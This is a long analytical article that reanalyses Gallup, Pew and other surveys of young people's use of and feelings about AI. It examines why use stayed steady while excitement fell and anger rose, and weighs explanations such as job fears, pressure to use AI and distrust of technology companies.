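Young people also came to see AI as less useful. The share who agreed that it can help them work faster fell from 66% to 56%, and the share who agreed that it can help them learn faster fell from 53% to 46%. But fewer expected AI to hurt their ability to think carefully about information, 42% in 2026 compared with 49% in 2025. Gallup describes the level of this concern as not significantly different, although a 7-point fall is larger than the margin of error for the whole sample.

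### The change among daily users and everyone else

Among daily users, excitement also fell by 18 points and hope by 11, which implies that 62% were excited and 49% hopeful in 2025. The margin of error for each change is about 9 points, so the fall in excitement is clear, but the fall in hope only just exceeds the margin.

Overall excitement could also have changed because the groups changed size. Daily users grew from 19% to 22% of Gen Z, and non-users shrank from 21% to 19%. Since daily users are the most excited group, this should have pushed the overall figure up. To estimate by how much, we can combine each group's excitement in 2025 with its size in 2026. Gallup found that about 10% of people who had never used AI were excited in 2025, which leaves about 37% for less frequent users:

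0.22 × 62 + 0.59 × 37 + 0.19 × 10 ≈ 37

The share of less frequent users is 59% here so that the groups add up to 100%. If only the group sizes had changed, excitement would have risen from 36% to about 37%. Instead it fell to 22%, so declines within the groups must have lowered it by about 15 points. Less frequent users account for around 10 of those points, because they are the largest group and their excitement dropped to just under 20%. Daily users account for about 4 points and non-users for 1.

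Hope followed a similar pattern. Among everyone except daily users, the share who felt hopeful fell from about 22% to 12%, almost as many points as among daily users. We group these respondents because Gallup's 2025 report has no figure for hope among non-users.

Gallup says daily users' anger and anxiety were statistically similar in 2025 and 2026, but it published the share who felt angry only for 2026, when it was 18%. If that share was also 18% in 2025, the share of everyone else who felt angry must have risen from about 23% to 35%.

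That estimate is fairly robust. The sample included so few daily users that Gallup could have missed a change of up to about 7 points in their anger. But even if anger among daily users had risen from 11% to 18%, that would explain only about 1.5 points of the 9-point overall increase, and anger among everyone else would still have risen by around 10 points. The increase therefore came mainly from people who use AI less than daily or not at all.

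Neither anger nor anxiety rose detectably among daily users, although Gallup concludes in its report that "negative sentiment is rising even among frequent users". Weekly users, who could reasonably count as frequent users too, may have become angrier, but the report gives no separate figures for them.

Gallup may be counting lost excitement as a negative emotion. Its executive summary cites the fall in excitement as an example of how "negative emotions have intensified", but daily users can lose excitement without becoming angry or anxious. The summary also says that daily users "have become less positive", which matches the data better.

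### Young adults' mood in other surveys

Pew has asked a similar question since 2021, so its results show when young adults' mood began to worsen. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report on 3,488 adults surveyed from June 22 to 28, 2026. These are the shares who felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life:

| | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
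|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Concern rose in every age group between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT came out. Since 2024 it has risen 16 points among adults under 30 and 4 points among those aged 30 to 49, but fallen 9 points among those aged 50 to 64. Young adults used to be the least concerned group, and now a majority of them are more concerned than excited.

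The latest one-year rise among young adults, from 47% to 55%, is less certain than the longer trend. If a fifth of Pew's respondents were under 30, the two surveys were the same size, and the weights were as uneven as Gallup's, the margin of error for the change would be nearly 8 points. The two-year rise is about twice that margin, so young adults' concern was probably already growing when Gallup first asked Gen Z about AI.

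Pew's respondents had to choose whether they were more concerned, more excited or equally both. The share of young adults who were more excited fell from 14% to 11% over the last year, much less than excitement fell in Gallup's survey. But Pew's share could miss some lost excitement, because someone who was equally excited and concerned in 2025 could lose their excitement and move to "more concerned" without ever having been counted as more excited.

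Gallup found a similar trend in another survey with Bentley University. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 47% of adults aged 18 to 29 believe AI does more harm than good, up from 36% in 2025 and 27% in 2024. The latest increase was the largest of any age group. Over the same year, the share of young adults with no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41%.

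This survey probably draws on the same panel as the Gen Z surveys, so who agrees to take part could skew both in the same way. Pew recruits its own panel, so its results are the better check on Gallup's.

The Bentley-Gallup results are also evidence against the idea that people will like AI more as they get to know it. The share of all adults who said they were at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026, and both familiarity and negative views increased in every age group. The Center for Social Informatics (2026) at the University of Ljubljana reports that the share of Slovenian internet users who use generative AI rose from 51% to 80% in a year, while enthusiasm began to fade and concern grew.

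These national trends don't show that using AI makes people dislike it. Using AI could slightly improve each person's view of it while news about AI worsens everyone's views by more. But any benefit from use was too small to keep public feeling from getting worse.

### Why people who use AI more might feel better about it

In 2026, daily users were 40 percentage points more likely than non-users to be excited about AI. Such a difference has three main possible explanations. Using AI may improve people's feelings about it, for example because they find it helpful or less powerful than they feared. People who already like AI may use it more. Or something else, such as a person's job, field of study or school, may affect both their use of AI and their feelings about it.

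If using AI improves people's feelings about it, schools and employers could reduce hostility by giving more people access. If people use AI because they already like it, wider access would mostly serve enthusiasts. If a person's job affects both their use and their feelings, the same tool could please a programmer who gets more done with it and anger an illustrator who is losing commissions to it.

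Gallup's 2025 report left open whether young people use AI more because they expect it to help with work and learning, or notice those benefits because they use it.

A third factor can create a large gap in excitement between daily users and everyone else, even if use has no effect on feelings. Suppose half of Gen Z is in jobs or courses where AI is useful and welcome, and in that half 40% use it daily and 40% are excited about it. In the other half, both figures are 4%. Overall, 22% would use AI daily and 22% would be excited, as in Gallup's 2026 survey. If use and excitement were unrelated within each half, 37% of daily users would still be excited, compared with 18% of everyone else.

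That 19-point gap is still smaller than the actual gap of 28 points (44% of daily users versus about 16% of everyone else), and it requires an extreme divide between the two halves. A single factor like this could therefore explain much of the pattern, but probably not all of it.

Use stayed about the same over the year, while excitement fell 14 points. This also rules out the simplest versions of the first two explanations, that feelings depend only on use and that use depends only on feelings. Something else must have changed young people's feelings, although use may still have a smaller effect.

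### How movement between groups can mislead

A repeated cross-section can't establish whether using AI improves feelings about it, because nobody knows how the 2026 respondents felt about AI or used it in 2025. The daily users of 2026 are also partly different people from those of 2025.

Excitement among daily users could fall without anyone's feelings changing. If everyone who used AI daily in 2025 still did and felt the same about it, and the group's three-point growth came from people who had to use AI for a job and felt no excitement, the share who were excited would fall from 62% to about 54%.

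With more turnover among daily users, newcomers could account for the whole 18-point fall in excitement. Daily users rose from 19 to 22 in every 100 members of Gen Z. If four of the original 19 had stopped and seven others had started, with hardly any of the seven excited, the share of daily users who were excited would have dropped to 44%.

Movement between usage groups can also make AI use look better for people's mood than it is. If daily users who become angry stop using AI, the remaining daily users would look content partly because the angry ones had left, and anger would appear to rise among non-users.

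But moving people between groups doesn't change the total, so the 14-point fall in excitement across all of Gen Z means that many young people did change how they felt. The surveys can't show how many of them were using AI daily at the time.

### Evidence that people differ before they use AI

Some people who choose to use AI like it before they start. *Familiarity with ChatGPT Features Modifies Expectations and Learning Outcomes of Dental Students* describes a study in which students could choose whether to use ChatGPT for learning. Only 13 (12.5%) were initially willing. Before the study began, those who went on to use it scored an average of 44.0 on a scale of expectations and attitudes, compared with 34.5 for a group that didn't use it. So part of the difference in attitudes between users and non-users can exist before any use, although the group of users was tiny and unusual in wanting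 to use AI.

Some of the link between use and feelings probably reflects age or something that comes with it, such as still being at school. The Up and Up, drawing on the 2026 Gallup data, reports that people aged 14 to 21 use AI more regularly and are less anxious about it than those aged 22 and over. Gallup's Zach Hrynowski told Axios that the oldest members of Gen Z are the angriest.

Adjusting for age and other basic characteristics doesn't settle whether using AI improves people's feelings about it. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) compares the attitudes of users and non-users of generative AI in 2024 Pew data, adjusting for age, gender, race, education, income, region and political ideology. Such an analysis can't adjust for characteristics that Pew didn't measure or show whether the use or the attitudes came first.

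General trust may be one of the missing characteristics. For *Political Trust and Attitudes Toward AI* (2026), Koivula, Oksanen and colleagues surveyed 8,806 people in six European countries three times. People with consistently higher political trust, especially trust in the European Union, had more positive and fewer negative attitudes to AI. Trust could explain the pattern in Gallup's data only if it also made people use AI more, which that result doesn't show.

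Field of study can't fully explain the link between heavier use and more positive feelings. *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025) covers only computing students, and those in college and university who used generative AI more tended to feel more positive about it.

High school students in the same study had fewer negative feelings about AI than college and university students, who were more skeptical and stressed. The high school students' attitudes were also more stable and increasingly positive, while college and university students more often became critical. This fits the idea that people who know less about AI can be more receptive to it, since university students have presumably learned more about how it works and where it fails. But university students are also older and closer to looking for a job, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of knowledge.

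Existing beliefs may matter at work as well. EIG's *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion* found that US workers who don't use AI are 31 percentage points more likely than users to call it a threat to jobs. EIG suggests that use may act as "exposure therapy" by making AI's limitations more obvious. But it also found that workers' existing beliefs predict their views of AI much better than age or political party, so people who avoid AI could have been more worried to begin with.

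### What happened when researchers assigned people to use AI

Randomized experiments avoid these problems by assigning people at random to use AI or not. The two groups should then start out with similar attitudes, jobs and backgrounds, so researchers can attribute a later difference in attitudes to AI use.

The clearest result in favour of use comes from *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024). In July 2023, the researchers gave three work tasks to 1,041 working-age UK adults who already had ChatGPT accounts. The tasks were improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a complex text. The researchers encouraged 504 participants to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to.

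They had predicted that using AI would make people more negative about it, but it did the opposite. Compared with the other group, people who used ChatGPT were:

- 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial, for themselves and in general
- 7 to 10 points less likely to see it as a threat to humanity or to want government limits on it

They were no more or less likely, on average, to expect to lose their jobs because of technology.

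These effects are modest compared with the gaps of about 40 points between daily users and non-users in Gallup's survey, though the sizes aren't directly comparable because the questions differ. Regular use over several years could have a larger effect than one session, or the effect could fade as the novelty wears off.

The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, because Haslberger and colleagues asked about attitudes immediately after the tasks. They also designed the tasks to show what generative AI can do, so people who mainly know AI through a chatbot that gets their homework wrong, or an employer that uses it to screen out their job applications, might react quite differently.

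Although participants had ChatGPT accounts, only 30% used ChatGPT at least weekly, and 23% never did. Excluding frequent users gave similar results. The effect may have differed between men and women. Using ChatGPT made men about 10 points more likely to say that AI has more benefits than drawbacks, but women only about 1 point more likely. The sample was too small to rule out chance as the cause of this difference.

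The results also come from an early stage of the technology. *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (University of St.Gallen, 2025) cautions that perceived job risk may rise as AI becomes more powerful and companies use it more widely. The tasks took place well before the recent fall in young people's enthusiasm.

An experiment from early 2023 suggests that first impressions of AI may not last. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave two writing tasks to 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, consultants and managers, and let half of them use ChatGPT for the second. Those participants enjoyed the work more and became both more excited and more concerned about AI's future effects on their occupation. Their overall optimism rose by 0.2 standard deviations, which is small compared with how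 much people differed from each other.

Noy and Zhang surveyed both groups again after two weeks and two months. By the first follow-up, the groups no longer differed in excitement, concern or optimism, but the ChatGPT group was still more likely to use the tool at work. After two weeks, 34% of that group had used it in their job in the past week, compared with 18% of the other group. After two months, the figures were 42% and 27%.

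The follow-ups show that the initial reaction faded, but they don't rule out that continued use improves feelings. They couldn't have detected even a fairly large effect of regular use on the people who took it up, because only about 15 more people in every 100 were using ChatGPT as a result of the experiment. Even if regular use raised a person's optimism by half a standard deviation, the average difference between the groups would be less than 0.1 standard deviations. With this many participants, the difference would have to be about 0.2 to be detectable.

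A single conversation with a chatbot may not measurably change how people feel about AI. In *Attitudes towards AI counseling*, one group talked to a support chatbot they believed was human, while the other group knew it was AI. General attitudes to AI didn't change significantly in either group, though each had only 55 people.

People can also come to like a chatbot without feeling better about AI in general. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants who had several sessions with a chatbot found it more competent and useful over time and felt closer to it. A young person might similarly come to like the chatbot they use for chemistry homework and still be angry about AI's effects on the environment. Gallup's statements are about how AI makes people feel, so they don't separate feelings about the tool a person uses from feelings about the technology as a whole.

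### Studies that follow the same people

Longitudinal studies can show how individuals' feelings change as their use changes. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed 114 adults from June 2024 to August 2025. All had taken part in a five-week study in 2024, in which some talked with an assigned chatbot about personal matters for at least 10 minutes a day and the others used AI as usual.

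The study looked at what predicts problematic use, meaning use that is hard to control and interferes with the rest of a person's life. People with stronger motivations for using AI, whether to escape problems or to find information, reported more problematic use a year later. Using AI to manage feelings and work through difficulties explained more of this link than how often people used it. If the same is true of feelings about AI, Gallup's question about frequency doesn't capture an important difference between users. But the study didn't test whether using AI changes people's attitudes to it. The sample was also small, and about a quarter of the original 149 participants were lost.

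A larger US study is better suited to testing this. Researchers in Tübingen, Germany, surveyed an American sample six times between September 2024 and July 2025, about two months apart, and asked about AI use, attitudes and knowledge each time (Faller, Henestrosa and colleagues, *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage*). They were still analysing the data in January 2026.

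One part of that analysis, described in Ehrhardt's *From Creepiness to Delegation*, compares each person with their own average. It tests whether people who trust AI more than usual in one survey are more willing than usual to delegate tasks to it in the next. Traits that stay the same across surveys can't explain such a result, but events still could, since a new job, for example, could change both use and trust within two months.

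The same approach could test whether young people feel better about AI after using it more, or use it more after coming to like it. But the Tübingen sample shrank from 1,007 people to 434 by the last survey, and people who lost interest in AI may have been among the most likely to drop out. No published study appears to have followed a large group of teenagers and young adults this way, and the experiments by Haslberger and colleagues and by Noy and Zhang tested adults doing work tasks. For Gen Z, the evidence that using AI improves feelings about it still comes mostly from comparing people who chose to use it with people who didn't.

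## Explanations for steady use and worsening feelings

Gallup asked young people how often they use AI and how it makes them feel, but not why they use it or what makes them angry about it. Every explanation of the results is therefore an inference from answers to other questions, other surveys or outside events. The most common explanations are that young people feel they have to use AI, fear for their jobs, think AI harms learning, or distrust technology companies.

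Each has to account for nearly flat use, less excitement and hope, more anger, and about as much anxiety as before.

### Feeling obliged to use AI

Gallup's Zach Hrynowski described the steady use to Axios as "reticent acceptance". In an interview with Walsh, he said that schools and workplaces are adopting AI, so even students who are nervous or angry about it recognise that they have to be familiar with it. The Walton Family Foundation goes further, writing that understanding how to use AI is "no longer optional" for Gen Z.

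Only about half of K-12 students agree. These are the shares who told Gallup that they expect to need AI, or to be ready to use it:

| K-12 students who expect to ... | 2025 | 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need AI skills for college or other classes after high school | 47% | 52% | +5 |
| Need AI skills in their future job or career | 45% | 48% | +3 |
| Know how to use AI in daily life when they finish high school | 44% | 56% | +12 |

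Only the last change is larger than its margin of error, so the share who expect to need AI may not have risen.

Gallup suggests that schools may have contributed to this confidence. In 2025, it found that 57% of students at schools with clear AI rules expected to be ready. If that figure applied to every school with rules, about 30% of other students would have expected the same. If the rules themselves made students more confident, their spread from 51% to 74% of students would then account for about 6 of the 12 points.

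These answers are weak evidence about why people use AI now. Gallup asked only K-12 students, who make up a little over a quarter of Gen Z, and its questions were about the future. A student who expects to need AI in a career doesn't necessarily need to use it now.

In its 2025 report, Gallup gave a different explanation, that young people used AI "likely because they acknowledge the potential benefits". Since then, the share who agree that AI can help them work faster has fallen by 10 points, but use has not fallen. This gives Hrynowski's explanation some support, because something besides a belief in the benefits may be keeping people using AI. However, 56% still agree that it speeds up work, more than the 51% who use it at least weekly. Many users may use it because it is convenient, whether or not they feel they have to.

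About a quarter of Gen Z AI users are angry about AI, but that doesn't show that anyone is making them use it.

### The survey of students who feel pressured

More direct evidence of pressure came on November 6, 2026, when Hale (2026), in *'Gen Z uses AI the way their grandparents smoked'*, reported that students feel pressured to use AI and that many would ban it if they could. Hale's source was probably a survey by Fizz, a social media app for college students, which produced both findings. Fizz did not issue its press release until November 17, so it would have had to share the results with journalists earlier.

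Fizz's *Gen Z Wants to Quit AI, But Can't* (2026) reports that 46.7% of students who use AI several times a day feel significant pressure to use it because they fear falling behind in the job market. The release doesn't give a figure for all students, so it can't show that students in general feel pressured. The release also reports that 55.7% of students would permanently ban AI, including one in five of the heaviest users.

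These percentages may not apply to college students in general. Fizz surveyed students in its campus communities, and it doesn't describe any random sampling or give a margin of error. It calculated each percentage from the people who answered that question, and their number fell from 9,727 on the first question to 5,282 on the last. People with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to finish.

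Other accounts of pressure are anecdotal. In Landymore's *College Students Consumed by “Resignation and Despair”*, Jeff Sharlet, who teaches writing at Dartmouth College, describes students who feel they cannot escape AI. In CBS News's *Why are more young people angry about AI?* (2026), psychologist Julie Lee says many of her young patients feel others are pushing it on them.

Two surveys give some reason to doubt that young people see AI skills as essential to success. Lin reports that only 18% of Gen Z workers in the Seramount survey want to build AI skills, and that older colleagues are far more eager. In the Fizz survey, just 3.7% of students ranked AI skills as the most valuable advantage for a successful career, compared with 27% for communication and people skills. These results are weaker evidence against the idea that young people feel pressured to use AI, because people can use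 a tool reluctantly without wanting to master it.

Pressure could also explain the worse mood, if it increased over the year. Fortune (2026) argues that young people dislike AI partly because it was assigned to them, whereas they discovered video games and social media for themselves. As evidence, it cites the growing share of students whose schools have AI rules. But a rule can restrict or forbid AI, and about a third of students at schools with rules did not say they were allowed to use it for schoolwork.

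Hrynowski told Walsh that guidance has the opposite effect, with students becoming a little less angry and anxious when a trusted adult, such as a teacher, shows them a good way to use AI. Being told to use AI may well affect students differently from being taught how to use it, but Gallup's published results don't separate the two.

### Fears about jobs

Hrynowski explains the anger by suggesting that AI may be reducing opportunities for entry-level workers, which fits the observation that the oldest members of Gen Z are the angriest. Hrynowski told The 74 that this was one of several "working theories" and described high school seniors and college students who worry that AI is taking the jobs they are preparing for. Those students are mostly younger than the angriest group, many of whom have been working for years.

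The report doesn't break down anger by age for either year. If the oldest respondents were already the angriest in 2025, their age alone wouldn't explain why anger rose.

Young workers became more negative about AI. In 2026, 48% of employed Gen Zers told Gallup that its risks in the workforce outweigh its benefits, up from 37%, while the share who said the opposite fell from 20% to 15%. If three quarters of Gen Z adults have jobs, the margin of error for the 11-point rise is about 6.5 points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

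However, the question as printed in the 2025 report asks about AI "in the workplace", while the answers printed in the 2026 report refer to AI "in the workforce". "Workplace" may make people think of mistakes or leaked data at their own company, while "workforce" may make them think of who will have a job. If respondents saw both versions, the change in wording could account for part of the rise.

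In 2026, 69% of workers told Gallup they would put more trust in work done without AI, while 28% chose work done with its help. The share choosing work without AI was 64% a year earlier, but the 5-point difference is within the margin of error. The answers concern the quality of the work, so they aren't evidence that people fear losing their jobs.

Pew asked adults more directly about jobs, and McClain and Park report the share who expect AI to lead to fewer US jobs over the next 20 years. The last column below shows how much the share who were more concerned than excited about AI changed over the same two years.

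| Age | Expected fewer jobs, 2024 | Expected fewer jobs, 2026 | Change in points | Change in concern, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% | +12 | +16 |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% | +8 | +4 |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% | +3 | −9 |
| 65 and over | 58% | 63% | +5 | 0 |

The more a group's pessimism about jobs grew, the more its general concern grew. This is consistent with job fears causing the worsening mood, but there are only four groups, and the margin of error for the change among under-30s is about 7 points. The worsening mood could also be causing the job fears, since people who come to dislike AI for other reasons may start to expect worse from it in general.

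College students are less worried about their own careers. In the Fizz survey, 83.9% thought the jobs they were preparing for would still exist. Among those who wanted to ban AI, 11.4% gave job loss as the reason, while 35.4% cited environmental damage and data centres. *Impacts of AI in Higher Education* (Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, 2026) reports that 84% of respondents at Dartmouth think AI is changing jobs in their chosen field rather than eliminating them. Dartmouth graduates have unusually good prospects, but Dartmouth (2026) also surveyed 1,003 college students nationwide and says students don't expect a "jobpocalypse".

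These results don't contradict Pew's, because someone can expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over 20 years and still expect to find work in their own field. Students may also worry about which career to choose. The 74 cites an earlier Gallup study in which 42% of bachelor's degree students had reconsidered their major because of AI.

Few young people say they have lost a job to AI. *Youth poll* (Talev, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,075 adults aged 18 to 34 by Axios and the polling company Generation Lab. In the survey, 3% said an employer had replaced them with AI, and another 24% said they knew someone this had happened to. The two figures are compatible. If 3% of young people had lost a job this way and each respondent knew the work history of nine others, about 24% would know at least one person who had (1 − 0.97⁹). However, people can be wrong about why they or their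 friends lost a job.

The research on employment doesn't yet settle whether young people are right to worry. Stewart and Tanner wrote in July 2026 that mass disruption of the labour market was not happening, though they described the data as very early. They added that companies may more often be using AI as an excuse for layoffs with other causes, a practice known as "AI-washing". Their summary covers the labour market as a whole, so it doesn't rule out harm to people looking for a first job. Companies can stop recruiting graduates without laying anyone off, and a fall in entry-level hiring may be too small to show up in total employment.

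Fear of losing a job should make people anxious, but anxiety about AI rose by only one point between Gallup's surveys. If jobs were the main cause, worsening prospects would have to have made young people angrier without making them much more anxious. That is possible if they were already worried in 2025 and have since decided who is to blame, but the surveys don't test this.

### Doubts about learning and thinking

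Gallup writes in its 2026 report that the growing scepticism "may be related to" concerns about work and learning. The strongest evidence seems to be that 80% of Gen Z think AI is likely to make learning harder, including 34% who think it very likely. The overall share is 83% among Gen Z adults and 74% among K-12 students, according to The 74.

The question was narrower than that summary suggests. Gallup asked about AI "designed to mainly complete tasks faster", while the report's text refers to "using AI tools" in general. The question's wording fits a tool that does students' homework more closely than one that explains it. The published results also have no 2025 figure, so they can't show that the concern grew.

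Other questions do have a trend. The 2026 figures for help with finding information and new ideas come from The 74:

| Belief about AI | 2025 | 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can help me work faster | 66% | 56% | −10 |
| Can help me learn faster | 53% | 46% | −7 |
| Will help me find accurate information | 43% | 37% | −6 |
| Will help me come up with new ideas | 42% | 31% | −11 |
| Will hurt my ability to come up with new ideas | 36% | 38% | +2 |
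| Will hurt my ability to think carefully about information | 49% | 42% | −7 |

All four measures of benefit fell by more than the 4.3-point margin of error for the whole sample, but neither measure of harm rose by that much. The share expecting AI to help them come up with new ideas fell by 11 points, while the share expecting it to harm this ability rose by only 2. The rest moved to the neutral answer, which grew from about 22% to 31%. Many young people seem to have stopped expecting AI to make them more creative without concluding that it will make them less creative.

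This kind of disappointment would explain the loss of excitement and hope better than the rise in anger. The causation may also run the other way, since people who like AI less for some unrelated reason may then judge it less useful. Gallup doesn't report whether the same people lost both their faith in the benefits and their excitement.

The fall in concern about critical thinking is harder to reconcile with growing fears. Gallup treats it as statistically insignificant, although it exceeds the margin of error and Hrynowski told CBS News that swings of 7 to 10 points in a year are "not just noise in the numbers".

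Gallup doesn't say which test it used, but it may have compared the gap between the shares expecting harm and help, which was 27 points in 2025 (49% versus 22%). The margin of error for a change in that gap is nearly 7 points, because it depends on two uncertain percentages in each year. If the share expecting help also fell by even one point, the gap would have narrowed by 6 points or less, which is not statistically significant. This is plausible, because belief in AI's benefits fell on every other question. Opinion on critical thinking would then have been no more negative overall than before, but the share expecting harm still fell.

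Young people have reasons to worry about AI's effect on learning. Stewart and Tanner cite an early study from the MIT Media Lab in which people who wrote an essay with a language model showed weaker neural connectivity and struggled to quote their own work accurately. They also cite a study of 319 knowledge workers in which those with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking, although the design couldn't show which caused which. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon found that 92% of students agree that using AI harms writing, though students also value it for answering questions about concepts and making practice quizzes.

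Such concerns might explain why someone dislikes AI, but they would normally lead that person to use it less. They explain steady use only with an added assumption, such as that students keep using AI because their classmates do, or because finishing tonight's homework matters more to them than how much they learn by the summer.

### Distrust of technology companies

Stewart and Tanner argue that Gen Z's hostility to AI continues a decade of declining trust in technology and social media companies. They cite a 2023 Brookings analysis of the American Institutional Confidence poll, in which the youngest group lost confidence in major technology firms faster than any other age group. That analysis also predicted that initial goodwill toward new technologies, such as language models, would fade sooner. Several of the companies that lost young people's trust now sell AI, so that distrust could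 have extended to their AI products.

Hrynowski also mentioned social media to The 74, noting that many respondents grew up while the US surgeon general was calling for warnings about its use. The article also mentions two jury verdicts from March 2026, one against Meta and YouTube in California and one against Meta in New Mexico. Gallup's interviews ended on March 4, so the verdicts can explain little of the result, if any.

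Young people and commentators often make the same connection. In *A chorus of Gen Z graduation boos*, Janfaza (2026) writes that young adults feel like guinea pigs again after smartphones, social media and Covid-19. An opinion piece in The Hechinger Report attributes a backlash against the whole technology industry to privacy scandals, layoffs and other social harms.

This ten-year decline can't by itself explain a 14-point fall in excitement in a single year. In March 2025, after most of that decade had passed, more of Gen Z was excited about AI than angry about it. Distrust of the industry may have made young people quicker to turn against AI, but something more recent would have had to trigger the change. One possible trigger is the growth of data centres. Stewart and Tanner report that 49% of Gen Z are very or extremely concerned about data centres' environmental impact, compared with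 37% of all adults. Fizz respondents who wanted to ban AI cited environmental impact more often than job loss.

Distrust is easier to reconcile with steady use. Many people kept using social media long after deciding it was bad for them or the country, and they may treat chatbots the same way.

Young people's gloom may also extend beyond technology. Generation Lab's chief executive, Cyrus Beschloss, told Talev that the young adults in its poll were "thumbs-down on everything" and that AI is easy to blame. In the same poll, 48% rated the economy as poor, and 78% thought finding a job would be difficult. But Gallup's *Walton Family Foundation Gen Z Research* describes Gen Z as generally optimistic about the future in 2026, though less confident of being prepared for it. Generation Lab also found that 71% were at least as comfortable with AI as a year earlier, which doesn't suggest a sharp fall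 in comfort, although that figure includes anyone who was uncomfortable both times.

### Fear of unfamiliar technology

An opposing view, associated with the psychologist John Protzko, is that people tend to fear technologies they didn't grow up with. The original research is Protzko and Schooler's *What I didn’t grow up with is dangerous* (2023). In December 2019, they gave 1,500 US adults a list of 24 technologies and social changes, from radio and novels to smartphones and single-parent families. Participants marked the ones they had experienced while growing up and, separately, the ones they thought were contributing to a decline among young people.

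People blamed newer items more. For example, 73% blamed social media but only 5% blamed the radio, which had worried many adults when it was new. People were also 56% more likely to blame something if they hadn't grown up with it. The researchers compared each person's answers with one another, so a general tendency to complain about young people can't explain the result.

The effect may be smaller than the 56% suggests. On average, 21% of participants blamed any given item, so the increase is roughly 9 percentage points. When the researchers also accounted for which item each answer concerned, the estimated effect fell to about 4 points. Part of the larger figure therefore seems to come from people finding some items more alarming, whether or not they grew up with them.

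Applying this to Gen Z and AI requires considerable extrapolation. Gallup asked young people about their own feelings, while Protzko and Schooler asked adults about harm to children. Their list also didn't include AI, and they collected their data almost three years before ChatGPT came out.

Still, we can test this idea. When ChatGPT appeared, the youngest members of Gen Z were about 10 and the oldest about 25, so the younger ones should be more relaxed about AI. They are, at least in their anxiety and their expectations for learning. But this could have other causes, since a 28-year-old has more reason than a 14-year-old to think about the job market.

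The change over time is the main evidence against unfamiliarity as the explanation. Young people had another year to get used to AI between the surveys, so their mood should have improved if unfamiliarity were the cause. Instead, Gen Z as a whole became angrier. Unfamiliarity might still help explain why some people are more worried than others.

People can also object to a technology without fearing it. An interview in the Harvard Gazette (2026) compares the AI backlash with that of the Luddites, English textile workers remembered for breaking machines, and notes that they weren't resisting the machines as such. A student who uses AI to revise for an exam but is angry at the companies selling it would be in a similar position.

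### Which explanations fit both results

What respondents said and what commentators inferred are easy to confuse, because articles often present them together.

| Explanation | What respondents said | What commentators inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | About half of K-12 students expect to need AI for study or work | This keeps young people using it |
| Jobs | 73% of adults under 30 expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs | This is making young people angrier |
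| Learning | Fewer of Gen Z expect AI to help them work, learn or have ideas | This lowered their enthusiasm |
| Distrust | Young adults lost confidence in technology companies | They transferred this distrust to AI |
| Unfamiliarity | Adults in 2019 more often blamed technologies they hadn't grown up with | Young people react to AI in the same way |

Necessity can explain why Gen Z kept using AI as their feelings about it worsened, but it explains the worsening only if the pressure to use AI grew. Unfamiliarity with AI and doubts about its effect on learning could affect feelings, but both would tend to reduce use. Distrust fits both results if people keep using AI because it is convenient, but it doesn't explain why feelings worsened when they did.

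Job fears and the need to use AI best fit both the steady use and the worsening feelings when combined. A difficult job market could make young people resent AI and also make them afraid to fall behind in using it. The Fizz question about pressure is the only one here that connects job fears with the need to use AI, and it comes from a weak sample. Young workers' lack of interest in building AI skills is evidence against this explanation.

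Steady use may need little explanation. Four in five members of Gen Z already used AI at least occasionally in 2025, and people often keep a habit after their enthusiasm fades. Fewer than half of daily users were still excited about AI in 2026.

Gallup could test these explanations by asking people who use AI at least weekly whether they would use it less if their school or employer didn't expect it. It could also ask angry respondents what they are angry about. Surveying the same people again a year later would show whether those who came to fear for their jobs were also the ones who became angry.
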